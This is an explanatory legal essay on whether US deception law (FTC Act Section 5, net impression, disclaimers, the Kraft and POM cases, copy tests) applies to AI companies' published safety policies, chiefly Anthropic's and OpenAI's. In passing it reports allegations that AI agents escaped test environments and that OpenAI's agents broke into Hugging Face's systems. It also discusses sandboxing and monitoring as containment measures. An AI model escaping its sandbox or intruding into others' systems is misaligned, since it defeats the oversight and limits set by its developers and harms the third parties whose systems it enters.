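# Net impression, disclaimers and deception law applied to AI companies' safety claims

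## Deception law and the question it raises for AI safety policies

American law forbids businesses to mislead the people they sell to. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, and every state has a similar statute. Whether a communication is deceptive under these laws depends on its net impression, which is the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from it, whatever its literal words. A footnote that limits or disclaims a misleading message often does not stop it from being deceptive. Regulators developed this doctrine in cases about products such as mouthwash, tires and tax refund services. AI companies now publish long documents about how they keep their systems safe, and how far the doctrine applies to those documents is an open question.

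A hypothetical company sells subscriptions to a chatbot and publishes a frontier safety policy, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The company writes that it tests its most capable models only on isolated machines, with staff watching at all hours. On the last page it adds that the document creates no enforceable duties, rights or guarantees. A year later, behind schedule, it tests a new model on machines that can reach the internet, with no staff watching at night, and does not revise the policy or tell anyone. Has it deceived anyone in the legal sense?

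The company is invented, but California's attorney general has made a similar accusation against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, though no court has tested it. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI told the public it controlled its experimental tests tightly and watched them constantly, but that the company overlooked or disregarded evidence that its AI agents were getting out of the test environment.

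### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*), makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful. The FTC enforces it, and private parties cannot sue under it. The FTC issues a complaint when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the section and that a case would serve the public interest. It then holds a hearing and, if it finds against the company, orders it to stop. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction (Fair, 2019). Banks, airlines, common carriers and a few other kinds of business are exempt, but the exemptions do not mention software or AI.

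The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly breaks one of its rules, or that engages in a practice despite actual knowledge that the Commission has already condemned it in an order against someone else. A company that violates a final order against itself also owes penalties, and each day of a continuing violation of that order counts separately. The statute caps penalties at $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation. If the invented chatbot company has no history with the FTC, it would probably face an order and no penalty. But if the order forbade the company to misstate its safety practices, every later misstatement of them would bring a penalty.

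Under the separate standard for unfairness, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Running a dangerous test on badly isolated machines might meet that standard regardless of what the company had published. A deception case does not require weighing injury against benefits, which is one reason the published policy matters so much.

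### What makes a practice deceptive

Section 5 does not define "deceptive". The FTC (1983) supplied a definition, over the dissent of two commissioners, in a letter to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that is now known as the Policy Statement on Deception. The letter states enforcement policy and is not a statute, but the Commission appended it to its decision in the *Cliffdale Associates* case, and the federal appeals court in Chicago cited it with approval in 1992, in a case about Kraft. The FTC (2016) restated its three elements in a later policy statement: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material.

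A representation can be express or implied. The wording of an express claim establishes its meaning. An implied claim is a message that consumers draw from a communication that does not state it outright. To identify one, the Commission looks at the whole document, the way phrases sit next to each other and the nature of the transaction, and sometimes also requires surveys or expert testimony. A company can also mislead by omitting a fact that its audience needs to avoid drawing a false conclusion. A representation or omission need only be likely to mislead, so no one has to show that it deceived a particular customer. The false impression does not have to concern how well the product works. In a 1965 case against Colgate-Palmolive, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an advertiser commits a material deceptive practice by giving television viewers the false impression that they are watching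 a real test when they are watching a mock-up. That holding is about advertising, but it is a fairly good fit for a company that misdescribes its own testing.

The reasonable consumer standard protects companies from liability for unreasonable readings of their claims. In the FTC's example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry is made in Denmark, but a baker who sells it is not liable for misleading them. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, however, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's perspective. For example, it considers what doctors know when an advertisement is directed at them.

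A claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, but a company can rebut the presumption with evidence. Where no presumption applies, the FTC may need proof of materiality, such as a survey or evidence that buyers pay more for a product with the advertised feature. The FTC treats consumer injury and materiality as the same concept, because people who would have chosen differently without the deception have been injured. Fair writes that the FTC need not prove actual injury.

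### The state statutes

Before the 1970s a cheated customer had little to sue on, and most states had no agency with the job of pursuing consumer fraud. State legislatures then passed statutes against unfair or deceptive acts, borrowing at least in part from the FTC Act and adding what it lacks, a right for consumers to sue. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, a survey for the National Consumer Law Center, found a broad ban on deception that both consumers and a state agency could enforce in 45 states and the District of Columbia. (Her counts date from March 2018, and legislatures and courts may have changed the picture in some states since.)

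The state attorney general usually enforces the statute and can ask a court to stop the practice, impose civil penalties and make the business return customers' money. Most states set the penalty between $1,000 and $50,000. Only Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming made the state prove in every case that the business acted knowingly or intentionally. Courts in Michigan and Rhode Island had read their statutes so narrowly that almost no consumer transaction fell under them.

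Consumers can sue for their losses and often for an additional sum, and in most states they can ask the court to order the business to pay their legal fees. The obstacles vary by state, and some would matter in a case about a safety policy. Seven states required a consumer to prove an effect on the public at large, and 21 gave no right to sue for an intangible injury such as an invasion of privacy. A paying subscriber to the hypothetical chatbot has at least spent money, but someone who paid nothing and was merely alarmed to learn about the unwatched tests would have no private claim in many states.

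California's Unfair Competition Law covers misleading advertising and any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. According to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property, and can get an injunction but no damages. Four nonprofits have invoked the law against five AI developers in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint opens with the danger of the technology itself. Unlike the nonprofits, state attorneys general don't have to show a loss of their own. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe.

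### Contract, negligence and fraud

The sentence on the last page of the invented policy makes most sense as a defense to a contract claim. A customer who sues for breach must show that the policy was part of a bargain with her, and the company can respond that it expressly declined to be bound. A deception claim does not require a bargain, because the wrong is creating a false belief, whether or not the company also had a contractual duty to the customer.

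The two kinds of claim overlap, because a broken promise can be evidence that the promise was misleading. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services among the practices found deceptive in past cases, and its examples include companies that did not honor delivery and money-back guarantees. In *Spiegel, Inc. v. FTC* (1974), the Seventh Circuit objected to promises of an unconditional "free trial" that had conditions, and remarked that "a good society depends upon promises being kept."

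Negligence is carelessness that injures someone, and it requires no statement. A company that had never published anything on safety could be liable for letting a model get into a stranger's servers if the stranger could prove a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting damage. A deception case over the invented policy would not require that kind of damage. It could succeed even if every unwatched test ran without incident, because the company would still have told its customers something untrue about how it ran the tests.

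At common law, a fraud victim has to prove, among other things, that the seller knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Carter calls the required proof "often insurmountable". Section 5 has no such requirement. According to the headnotes to *Beneficial Corporation*, a 1976 decision of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit about a tax preparation company, intent to deceive is not an element of a deceptive-advertising charge. If the chatbot company's policy staff wrote the document in good faith and its engineers later cut corners without telling them, a fraud claim would be hard to prove, but a Section 5 claim would be about as strong as before.

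Intent can still matter as evidence. The FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the company meant to make it. An internal email about using the safety policy to reassure customers would therefore help the government, though the government could win without it.

### The argument that a safety policy can deceive

With those pieces in place, the case against the invented company has five premises. Each has an obvious objection.

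1. By publishing the policy, the company makes a representation about how it tests and guards its models. Objection: this is a contribution to public debate, and the FTC polices only commercial speech.
2. The policy's net impression is that the safeguards are in force. Objection: a reasonable reader sees plans and ambitions in a fast-moving field, and some of the language is puffery, praise too vague for anyone to rely on.
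3. The disclaimer of legal obligation does not change that impression. Objection: a reader who learns that the company refuses to be bound has fair warning that it may act otherwise.
4. The message reaches consumers and is material to them. Objection: regulators, researchers and journalists read safety policies, and people choosing a chatbot do not.
5. The company's practice departs from the policy. Objection: a plan that the company sincerely held and later changed was true when the company wrote it.

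The claim in this form requires all five to hold. If they do, the company has engaged in a deceptive practice under Section 5, and very likely under most of the state statutes.

The government can cite the 1983 statement's favorable treatment of safety claims on materiality and its warning that pro forma disclaimers may not cure an otherwise deceptive message. The company can cite the FTC's general practice of not pursuing puffery or honestly stated opinions whose limits consumers understand. Both sides can use the rule about target audiences. Experts know that companies hedge, so a policy written for experts is less likely to mislead by its tone. But an expert who reads that tests run only on isolated machines will take that as a statement of fact about the machines, and has less reason than most readers to discount it as sales talk.

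The objections about commercial speech and about audience both depend on whom the company wrote for. The FTC expressly limited its 2016 statement to commercial speech, roughly speech tied to selling, which it identifies using factors from a 1988 case involving the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. A policy that is posted on a research page and never comes up in a sale is a poor candidate for a deception claim on both grounds. If the sales team sends it to a corporate customer that has asked about safety, both objections become harder for the company to make.

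The last premise depends on timing. If the invented company had revised its policy before moving its tests, it could say that its current policy was accurate at the time, though customers who signed up under the old one might still complain. Instead, it left the old text online after its practice changed. This makes the objection about sincere plans much weaker, because the policy describes present practice (tests run only on isolated machines, and staff watch at all hours), and that description became false on the first night staff were not watching.

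## What AI safety policies say and what they disclaim

The invented company made an unqualified claim about its testing and put a disclaimer on the last page. Real safety policies are about twenty pages long and mix reports, promises, plans and opinions, sometimes within one paragraph. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, and Microsoft and Meta have similar documents. OpenAI's policies currently matter most in court because California and Florida have sued the company.

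### Voluntary policies and compliance frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a new document and keeping the old one.

The first sentence of Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, describes the policy as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the existing scaling policy would stay voluntary and would reflect the company's own view of best practice, even where that differs from what regulators require.

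OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a threat with no ready precedent. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the California law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) announced that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach.

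The newer framework also contains a sentence that a plaintiff would want to quote. The two documents, OpenAI writes, "together describe OpenAI's practices". That makes it harder for the company to argue later that the Preparedness Framework is only a set of ambitions. (Whether the statutory duty to publish changes a company's exposure is a separate matter, which depends on the statutes.)

### Five kinds of statement

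Whether a sentence can support a deception claim depends partly on its type. The sentences in these policies are statements of past fact, descriptions of present practice, conditional promises, goals or opinions about risk.

Statements of past fact are the easiest to check, because they are already either true or false when a company publishes them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and listed its shortfalls on a version-history page. Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest evaluations at the time "were completed 3 days later than the 3-month interval". Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, and the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Few people would sue over such admissions, but companies also use statements of past fact to reassure.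 In a post about its latest rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it "activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025". ASL-3 is a tier of protections, mainly against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and against theft of the model.

OpenAI's compliance framework has the clearest statements of present practice. In it, OpenAI writes that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," meaning that models run in a closed-off software environment with limited outbound network traffic. This is the nearest real counterpart to the invented company's isolated machines, but it is a bit weaker. "By default" allows exceptions, and the sentence appears in a table row about insider threats, next to employee screening, so OpenAI could say that it concerns staff stealing models rather than models getting out. OpenAI also writes that "environments are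 continuously monitored" and that it can respond to incidents around the clock (written as "27/7/365", presumably a slip).

Anthropic's current scaling policy has few sentences like these, because most of it is in the future tense. The company describes its present safeguards in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. A lawyer looking for a false statement about those safeguards would probably do better to start with the reports.

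A safety policy written in the present tense can make a promise look like an existing practice. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI reported in the same document that its evaluations had so far found none of its models capable enough to pose severe risks. If so, it had not yet had occasion to hold back a High model, and the sentence is a promise about what it will do when it has one.

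The core of these documents is a set of promises to adopt safeguards if a model turns out to be dangerous enough. In the strictest promise in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI kept its promise only if it specified such safeguards before it continued developing Astra. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leadership decides whether safeguards are good enough.

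Anthropic's promises to delay AI development depend on its competitors as well as its own models. An appendix covers "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own risk reduction matches theirs. If one capable competitor is careless, neither promise applies, and Anthropic writes only that it "would strongly consider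 pausing".

Some promises are unconditional. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. An outsider with a cooperative source could check whether it keeps either promise.

Anthropic sets out its goals mainly in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document of plans for improving its safeguards. Under its scaling policy, these are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company will grade itself on them in public. The same goals can look firmer in the policy's main table. In a column of company plans, under the words "We will", Anthropic lists achieving an "eyes on everything" state, which means logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for problems. The February announcement lists the same project as an example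 of a Roadmap goal. A reader who starts with the table therefore sees a promise where the introduction describes an ambition.

Opinions about risk are judgments that the company presents as its own. For example, Anthropic concluded that its 2024 shortfalls "posed minimal risk to the safety of our models". Opinions can also look like facts. OpenAI wrote in April 2025, "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability". Under OpenAI's framework, however, a threshold decision reflects a holistic judgment of all the evidence, and test scores are only one part of it. The sentence is therefore an opinion that also implies a factual claim, that OpenAI had done the tests on which to base it.

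### Qualifying text and where it sits

The invented company's policy ended with a disclaimer of legal obligation. Anthropic's current scaling policy has no such sentence, and neither does either of OpenAI's frameworks. The closest wording is softer. "Voluntary" explains why Anthropic adopted its policy, and is not obviously a warning against relying on it. Anthropic called some descriptions of planned safeguards "non-binding" in 2024 and the Roadmap targets "nonbinding but publicly-declared" in 2026, but those words cover particular plans, not the whole policy. The Preparedness Framework invites reliance by calling for accountability "so that the public, governments, and our industry peers can trust in our adherence".

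This changes the argument's third premise, at least for these two companies. They can't point to a blanket refusal to be bound, so they would have to rely on other qualifications, which appear in many different places.

| Type of text | Example | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| No legal obligation | None in Anthropic's scaling policy or in either OpenAI framework | Nowhere |
| Right to amend | OpenAI: "a living document and will be updated" | Appendix on page 15; Anthropic has similar words in its opening paragraph |
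| Discretion | OpenAI: leadership makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks" | The same appendix |
| No guarantee | Anthropic: "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape" | The same table cell as the plan it limits |
| Narrow definition | OpenAI: "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Footnote on page 1 |
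| "As is" supply | The customer takes the service without warranties | Separate terms of service |
| Error notice | The chatbot can make mistakes | On the product's screen |

Safety policies differ in how close they put a qualification to the promise it limits. Anthropic's "no guarantee" wording is hard to miss because it ends the sentence saying that the company expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on weapons risks. The first page of OpenAI's policy includes the sentence "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". Eleven pages later, an exception allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. Three pages after that, the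 policy allows leadership to decide without the internal Safety Advisory Group that normally reviews safeguards. All of these passages are in plain English, and a careful reader would find them.

The footnote on severe harm may matter most. OpenAI promises to minimize the risk of severe harm before it releases a dangerous model, but the footnote excludes any accident that kills only dozens of people. OpenAI's compliance framework sets a much lower bar, and its risks include an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A customer who has read one document could easily misunderstand the other.

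Other qualifications are single words inside a promise. In its compliance framework, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, which commits it to nothing, and calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". Anthropic promises that when a Risk Report describes safeguards that are in place, it will keep its practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. So if Anthropic loosened a safeguard in January and disclosed this in a report that spring, it would have kept its promise. The invented company could not rely on such a clause because it told nobody.

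Error notices and "as is" terms are common in consumer software, but they mostly don't address safety claims. A subscriber who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes learns that its answers may be wrong, but not whether the company isolates its test machines. A statement that limits a claim with a fact is more useful to her. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, when OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, it added that current models do not yet fully reflect the update. That is close to a true qualifying disclosure, because readers can learn from it how far the description holds today.

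### Notice of changes

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to change their policies and promise to tell people when they do. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before its effective date and to record the differences in a changelog. OpenAI promises to publish material updates to its compliance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. It also promises to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year.

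A policy can also go out of date when its publisher doesn't update it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18, 2026 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, in a post that linked to the page announcing the April 2025 version. That version contains the statement that OpenAI possesses no Critical models. The date on its cover helps OpenAI because it shows readers how old the statement is, but a reader who follows a link from a September 2026 post might reasonably take the document as current.

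*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper from December 2025, scored the developers' policies on four dimensions of risk management. The median company scored between 16% and 21% on each dimension, and a company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored only 54% overall. The paper also found that some commitments appear to have weakened over successive revisions without clear justification.

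### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-documented change is to an Anthropic promise often called its pause pledge. Anthropic organized its first policy around AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the U.S. government's biosafety levels for laboratories. A more capable model would need a higher level of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would normally have to wait. But the 2023 version left room to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, and under a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to.

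The opening sentence stayed the same for some time. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, includes it again, and Anthropic repeated the commitment that month in a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Over the same period, the company changed the rules that defined the commitment. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and turned one capability that had automatically required stronger safeguards into a "checkpoint" for further study. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change and also added new danger thresholds, so not every revision loosened the policy. But a customer who checked only the opening sentence would have thought nothing had changed.

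The policy's changelog for March 2025 records that Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. The version-history page describes the same update as minor and does not mention this. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change when the company released Claude 4 Opus, and later clarified that a marked-up PDF linked from the version-history page did discuss it. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but in a place where few customers would look.

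On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the entire industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. Version 3.0 also replaces the old pledge, which had an exception for competitors in a footnote, with promises to delay that apply only in certain competitive situations.

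The announcement gives three reasons. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, in a climate that favored competitiveness over safety. One company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. The current policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others kept going, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic writes that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

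That is a fairly candid account of the reasons, and a less candid account of what changed. The post talks of "more realistic unilateral commitments" and of restructuring, and says at length what the new policy adds. The word "pause" does not appear in it, and neither does the old pledge. A reader who knew the pledge could work out that it had gone, but a newcomer would learn mainly about Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The policy itself is more direct: its introduction states that the previous version committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and that the new approach is a change. (Given the old footnote, that slightly overstates how firm the earlier commitment was.)

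Anthropic says it changed its rules before reaching the levels where the old ones would have become unworkable. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A critic could say that Anthropic rewrote the rules just before they became burdensome, and the company could answer that an honest company should change its rules at that point. For a deception claim, it matters more that Anthropic published the new text on the day it took effect, which the invented company did not do. A customer who relied on the old pledge may still have a complaint, but that is a question about changed promises.

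In April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy after readers pointed out language that could be clearer. The policy now states that the company is free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even where the policy does not require one. Anthropic presents this as a clarification, not a substantive change, which seems right because version 3.0 did not forbid a pause. But every company is already free to pause, whereas the 2023 pledge had limited Anthropic's freedom to continue.

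The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, defended the rewrite on balance. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. Deception law gives some support to the first point, because a company that withdraws a promise it does not expect to keep removes a false statement from its website.

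## Net impression: how the overall message is found

The FTC and the courts first work out the net impression, or overall message, of the whole document, then ask whether that message was false or unsupported and whether it was material. A document can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, and a doubtful sentence can be harmless in context. Sorting a safety policy's sentences into facts, promises and goals therefore does not settle whether the policy is misleading.

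### From the document to the message

The FTC first looks at the entire advertisement, transaction or course of dealing. Its 1983 statement quotes an appeals court on considering "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Pictures, layout and format count as well as words. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015, published in the Federal Register in 2016) cites a 1960s newspaper column that described local restaurants. The Commission concluded that the column, which was advertising, needed a clear label because it looked like an independent review.

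Safety policies, with their version numbers, defined terms and footnotes, look more like technical standards than sales brochures. Few readers would mistake OpenAI's framework for somebody else's work, as they could with the restaurant column. But the resemblance to a standard probably leads people to take the claims inside more literally than they would take a slogan.

The second step is to identify the audience. The rule on targeted audiences helps a company that advertises drugs to doctors, but it can hurt a seller who targets terminally ill people. They may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure, so the seller can be liable for a claim that healthy readers would dismiss. In a case about land sales, the Commission weighed the sellers' statements in light of the buyers' "sophistication and understanding".

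An express claim needs little interpretation, but an implied one needs more. In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), Judge Flaum illustrates the difference with a car that gets only 10 miles per gallon. One advertiser expressly and falsely claims that it gets 30. Another calls the car the "Miser", shows it driving past one gas station after another and describes it as inexpensive to operate. The second advertiser's claim is also deceptive, even though it gives no mileage figure.

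The placement of statements can by itself create a claim. Warner-Lambert put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" on its Listerine label immediately before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two together conveyed that the mouthwash could cure or prevent colds.

The last step is to ask whether at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be likely to take away each claim. That minority need not include the most sophisticated consumers. In a commentary on the POM Wonderful case, described below, the FTC concluded that advertisers must be able to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of their ads, not just the one they prefer.

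### Kraft and the calcium in five ounces of milk

In the early 1980s Kraft was losing market share to imitation cheese slices, which cost less and contained little or no natural cheese. It responded with a national campaign about the milk in Kraft Singles. In one commercial, which ran in versions from 1985 to 1987, a mother admits she thought of skimping on her daughter. She says, "Imitation slices use hardly any milk. But Kraft has five ounces per slice," and adds that this gives the girl's bones the calcium they need. On the screen, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark.

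Kraft did use five ounces of milk to make each slice. But processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as a Kraft Single. The FTC accused Kraft of implying that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that Singles have more calcium than most imitation slices. Kraft conceded that both claims would be false if it had made them, so the dispute was about what the ads conveyed and whether consumers cared.

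The Commission found the milk claim in four features of the commercial: the word "has", the repetition of the exact amount, the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and the pictures of milk reaching the mark. It found the comparison in the words "hardly any" and "but", and in the contrast between a glass with very little milk and one filled to five ounces.

In a second ad, schoolchildren posed for a class picture while an announcer talked about milk and calcium. An administrative law judge, the official who first hears a case at the agency, found both claims there too. The Commission found only the milk claim, because nothing in the ad's words or images suggested a comparison with imitation slices and the outside evidence did not support one.

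Kraft defended the class-picture ad as literally true, since the slices were made from five ounces of milk and contained a lot of calcium. Flaum answered that "even literally true statements can have misleading implications", and that the average consumer is unlikely to know how much calcium processing removes. Kraft also argued that nobody could believe a three-quarter-ounce slice contains five ounces of milk, but people could still believe that it contains the calcium in five ounces of milk. The Seventh Circuit upheld the FTC's order in full.

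Two true claims can also together imply a false one. The makers of Doan's pills truthfully advertised that the product was effective against back pain and that it contained an ingredient not found in other over-the-counter painkillers. According to the opinion in *Novartis v. FTC*, the Commission found in 1999 that the two claims together implied that the special ingredient made Doan's better than its rivals at relieving back pain.

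### POM Wonderful and "promising" research

POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements, advertised its products with medical research it had paid for. Judge Srinivasan (2015) describes that research in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, the federal appeals court in Washington's decision on the FTC's case against the company. In one study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice for a year and nine did not. A measure of plaque fell by up to 30% in those who drank it. Two larger studies, with 73 and 289 participants, then found no statistically significant difference between juice and placebo. In 2008 and 2009 POM ran a $1 million campaign that featured the 30% result and did not mention the later studies.

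The Commission distinguished between efficacy claims, that a product works, and establishment claims, that science has proved it works. An advertiser who makes an establishment claim must have that proof. The Commission found efficacy claims in 36 of POM's ads and promotional items, and establishment claims in 34 of those. It accepted that an ad can mention a study without claiming proof, but POM went further by tying the results to particular diseases, using medical symbols and advertising the tens of millions of dollars it had spent on research.

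Some of POM's ads were more careful. In *Playboy* in July 2010, it described its results as "promising" and its studies as "initial" or "preliminary". The Commission found that these adjectives did not change the net impression, because the ad was otherwise wholly positive about the results, and a word like "promising" is itself praise. The court saw no reason to disturb that finding. (It did strike down part of the order, which would have required two clinical trials before POM could make any future claim about disease.)

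An AI developer could write a safety page in the same style, giving the size of its safety budget, naming the outside experts who tested its model, and reporting "encouraging" results. Readers might conclude that testing had established that the model was safe. If the developer had left out less encouraging tests, its position would be much like POM's. Anthropic's 2024 list of its own shortfalls is a contrast, because publishing bad results beside good ones makes that impression less likely.

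### When the FTC needs a survey

On appeal, Kraft mainly argued that the FTC should have to prove implied claims with evidence from consumers. It said that five commissioners could not reliably guess what shoppers see in an ad, and that they were predisposed to find whatever claims the complaint listed. It also noted that courts usually require such evidence in private suits over implied claims under the Lanham Act, the federal statute that lets businesses sue over false advertising.

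Flaum held that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis if the implied claims are "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". He reasoned that implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and that only the obvious ones require no outside evidence. He relied on a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer whose advertisement said clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they would still owe court costs. The Court thought the danger of deception was so evident that the state did not need a survey.

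When the meaning is less clear, the FTC's case can fail without outside evidence. In *Leonard Porter*, the Commission dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft products sold in Alaska. The agency's lawyers argued that buyers would assume Alaska natives had made them by hand, but they had no evidence of this, and the Commission would not infer it from the goods alone.

The invented company wrote that it tests its most capable models only on isolated machines. That is an express claim, and no regulator would need a survey to interpret it. OpenAI's sentence about sandboxed model execution "by default" is harder to interpret. Some readers may take it to mean that no model can reach the internet during a test, but that message is not obvious because the sentence is in a table row about insider threats. A regulator who relied on that reading should probably commission a survey first.

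### How a copy test works

A copy test is a survey that shows people an advertisement and asks what message they took from it. Researchers recruit people from the relevant audience and randomly divide them into two groups. One group sees the challenged ad, and the control group sees the same ad without the element suspected of misleading people. Both groups then answer the same questions, usually starting with open-ended ones ("What, if anything, does this page tell you about testing?") before moving to specific ones. The answer choices should include "the page doesn't say" and "don't know".

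The researchers then subtract the control group's result from the other group's, because some people agree with almost anything a survey suggests and others already believe the claim before they see the ad. Srinivasan explains the same logic for clinical trials, where a control group separates the effect of a treatment from everything else and random assignment makes it likely that the two groups start out alike. In a copy test, the treatment is the challenged wording.

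Suppose the invented company also has a public safety page with two sentences: "We have built an isolated test facility, staffed at all hours. We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release." Both are true, but the company runs most of its tests elsewhere, on machines that can reach the internet. Together, the sentences may imply that the company tests every model in the isolated facility.

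Researchers show this page to 200 subscribers and a version without the first sentence to another 200. In the first group, 90 people (45%) answer that the company tests every model in isolation, compared with 42 (21%) in the control group. The difference, 24 percentage points, is the best estimate of the share of readers the facility sentence misled. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so the true figure is probably between 15 and 33.

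If 82 people (41%) in the control group had given the same answer, the difference would have been only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Many subscribers would still have the wrong idea, but the test would not show that they got it from the sentence about the facility. They might have assumed that all AI companies work this way, or got the idea from the other sentence, which was also on the control page. A regulator who suspected the other sentence would need a new test with a different control.

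It is unclear whether 24 points would be enough, because the 1983 statement does not put a number on "a significant minority", and neither does Flaum or Srinivasan. The percentages in the Kraft opinion mostly concern materiality. The Commission relied on a Kraft survey in which 71% of respondents rated calcium as extremely or very important to their decision to buy Singles. Kraft cited another survey, in which only 1.7% said they would stop buying if they learned how much calcium processing removed, but the court did not accept that this disproved materiality.

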